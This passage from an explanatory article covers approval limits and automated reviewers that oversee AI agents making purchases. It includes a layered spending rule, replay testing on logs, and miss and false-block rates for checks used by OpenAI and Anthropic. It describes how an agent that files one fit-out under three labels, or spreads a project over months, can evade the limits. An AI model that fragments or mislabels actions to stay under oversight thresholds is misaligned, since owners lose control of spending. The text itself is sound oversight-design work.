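Yan built software that sorts tools into categories like these, using a language model to read each tool's description. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one kind of action, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced missed blocks to 11% but raised wrongful stops to 7%. The software judged what a tool could do in general without looking at individual calls, so an approval limit would also need the amount or the number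 of records or recipients from each call.

### A layered rule for the purchasing log

Several limits can apply at once, with each catching some of what the others miss. Suppose the firm uses three, and the agent asks if an action would exceed any of them:

| Layer | What it adds up | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Call | The money one call commits the firm to | $1,000 |
| Project | Spending on one project, including purchases the agent has planned | $1,000 |
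| Month | Spending in the past 30 days that the owner hasn't approved | $2,000 |

Each request lists the purchases that make up the total. When the owner approves it, those purchases no longer count toward the monthly limit. If she approves a project, that also covers later purchases for it up to a cap ($2,500 for the fit-out). The retry in call 8 counts as a repeat.

The result depends on how well the agent describes the fit-out. The last row uses the earlier case where the agent files the monitors, desks and chairs under three different purposes.

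| How the agent describes the fit-out | Agent asks before | Already spent on the fit-out | Needless escalations | Undertakings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As one project, planned in advance | Monitors, subscription | $0 | None | None |
| With the right label on each purchase, but no plan | Desks, subscription | $880 | None | None |
| With three different labels | Chairs, subscription | $1,640 | None | None |

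The call limit catches the subscription in every case. With the wrong labels, no project total reaches $1,000 before the subscription, but the chairs would bring unapproved spending for the month to $2,470. The owner then sees the monitors, desks, paper and chairs in one list and can recognize the fit-out herself.

The monthly limit will cause needless escalations later. The paper, ticket and plumber cost $1,090 in eight days. If routine spending continued at that rate, it would reach $2,000 about every 15 days, and the agent would ask the owner about purchases she was happy to leave to it. Raising the limit to $4,000 would halve the number of these requests, but the fit-out with the wrong labels would go through without her approval. Even at $2,000, a mislabeled project costing $1,450 could get through, as could a larger one spread over several months.

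### Testing a rule on past logs

These limits suit a log with known answers, so a firm should test them on its own records before relying on them. It can run several months of past tool calls through the rule in their original order, using only the information available at the time of each call. It should count the gaps, needless escalations and total requests, and record how much the agent had already spent when it first asked.

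To establish the right answers, the owner should mark which purchases belonged to one undertaking before she sees what the rule did. She should preferably do this without being reminded how each purchase turned out, since Ulatowski's students counted actions differently when the result was bad. She also has to look through all the purchases, including small ones, because a list of past approval requests omits purchases the agent made without asking.

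Past approvals are poor reference answers, and approval rates are poor evidence of care, because users may approve requests without reading them. OpenAI tested an automated reviewer for Codex on its own staff's sessions from March 2026, comparing its decisions with requests that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that needed permission. This is a useful measure of how rarely it would get in the way, but some of those users may not have read what they approved. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference.

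Anthropic measured both errors for its automated check. On 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, it missed 17%. A faster first stage missed 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5%.

The choice between the two versions depends on how common dangerous actions are. If ten in every 10,000 calls were dangerous, the full check would miss about one more of them than the first stage alone, but would wrongly block about 810 fewer calls. It would be the better choice unless a missed action did more than about 780 times as much harm as a wrongful block. If dangerous actions were ten times as common, that threshold would be about 77 times.

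The sample of 52 is also small. A miss rate of 17% means about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. A firm with four undertakings a week above its limit would need nearly eight weeks of logs to collect 30. Even if the rule caught all 30, its true miss rate could be almost 10%.

OpenAI found too few dangerous cases in its internal sessions, so it added artificial ones. A firm could do the same by splitting real projects from its logs across more sellers, dates or labels. It should also choose its limits using some months of logs and test them on others, to check that the limits work on records that weren't used to set them. A few months after adopting the rule, the firm should repeat the test on new logs in case the agent has started to plan differently.

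A replay can't measure *s*(*n*), because nobody is answering the requests. With the owner's agreement, the firm could plant harmless test requests that she ought to refuse, such as a payment to a seller that doesn't exist, and record whether she notices. These tests should be rare, because they add to the number of requests. If she approves most of them, the firm should reduce the number of requests or make them more informative before grouping more purchases together.
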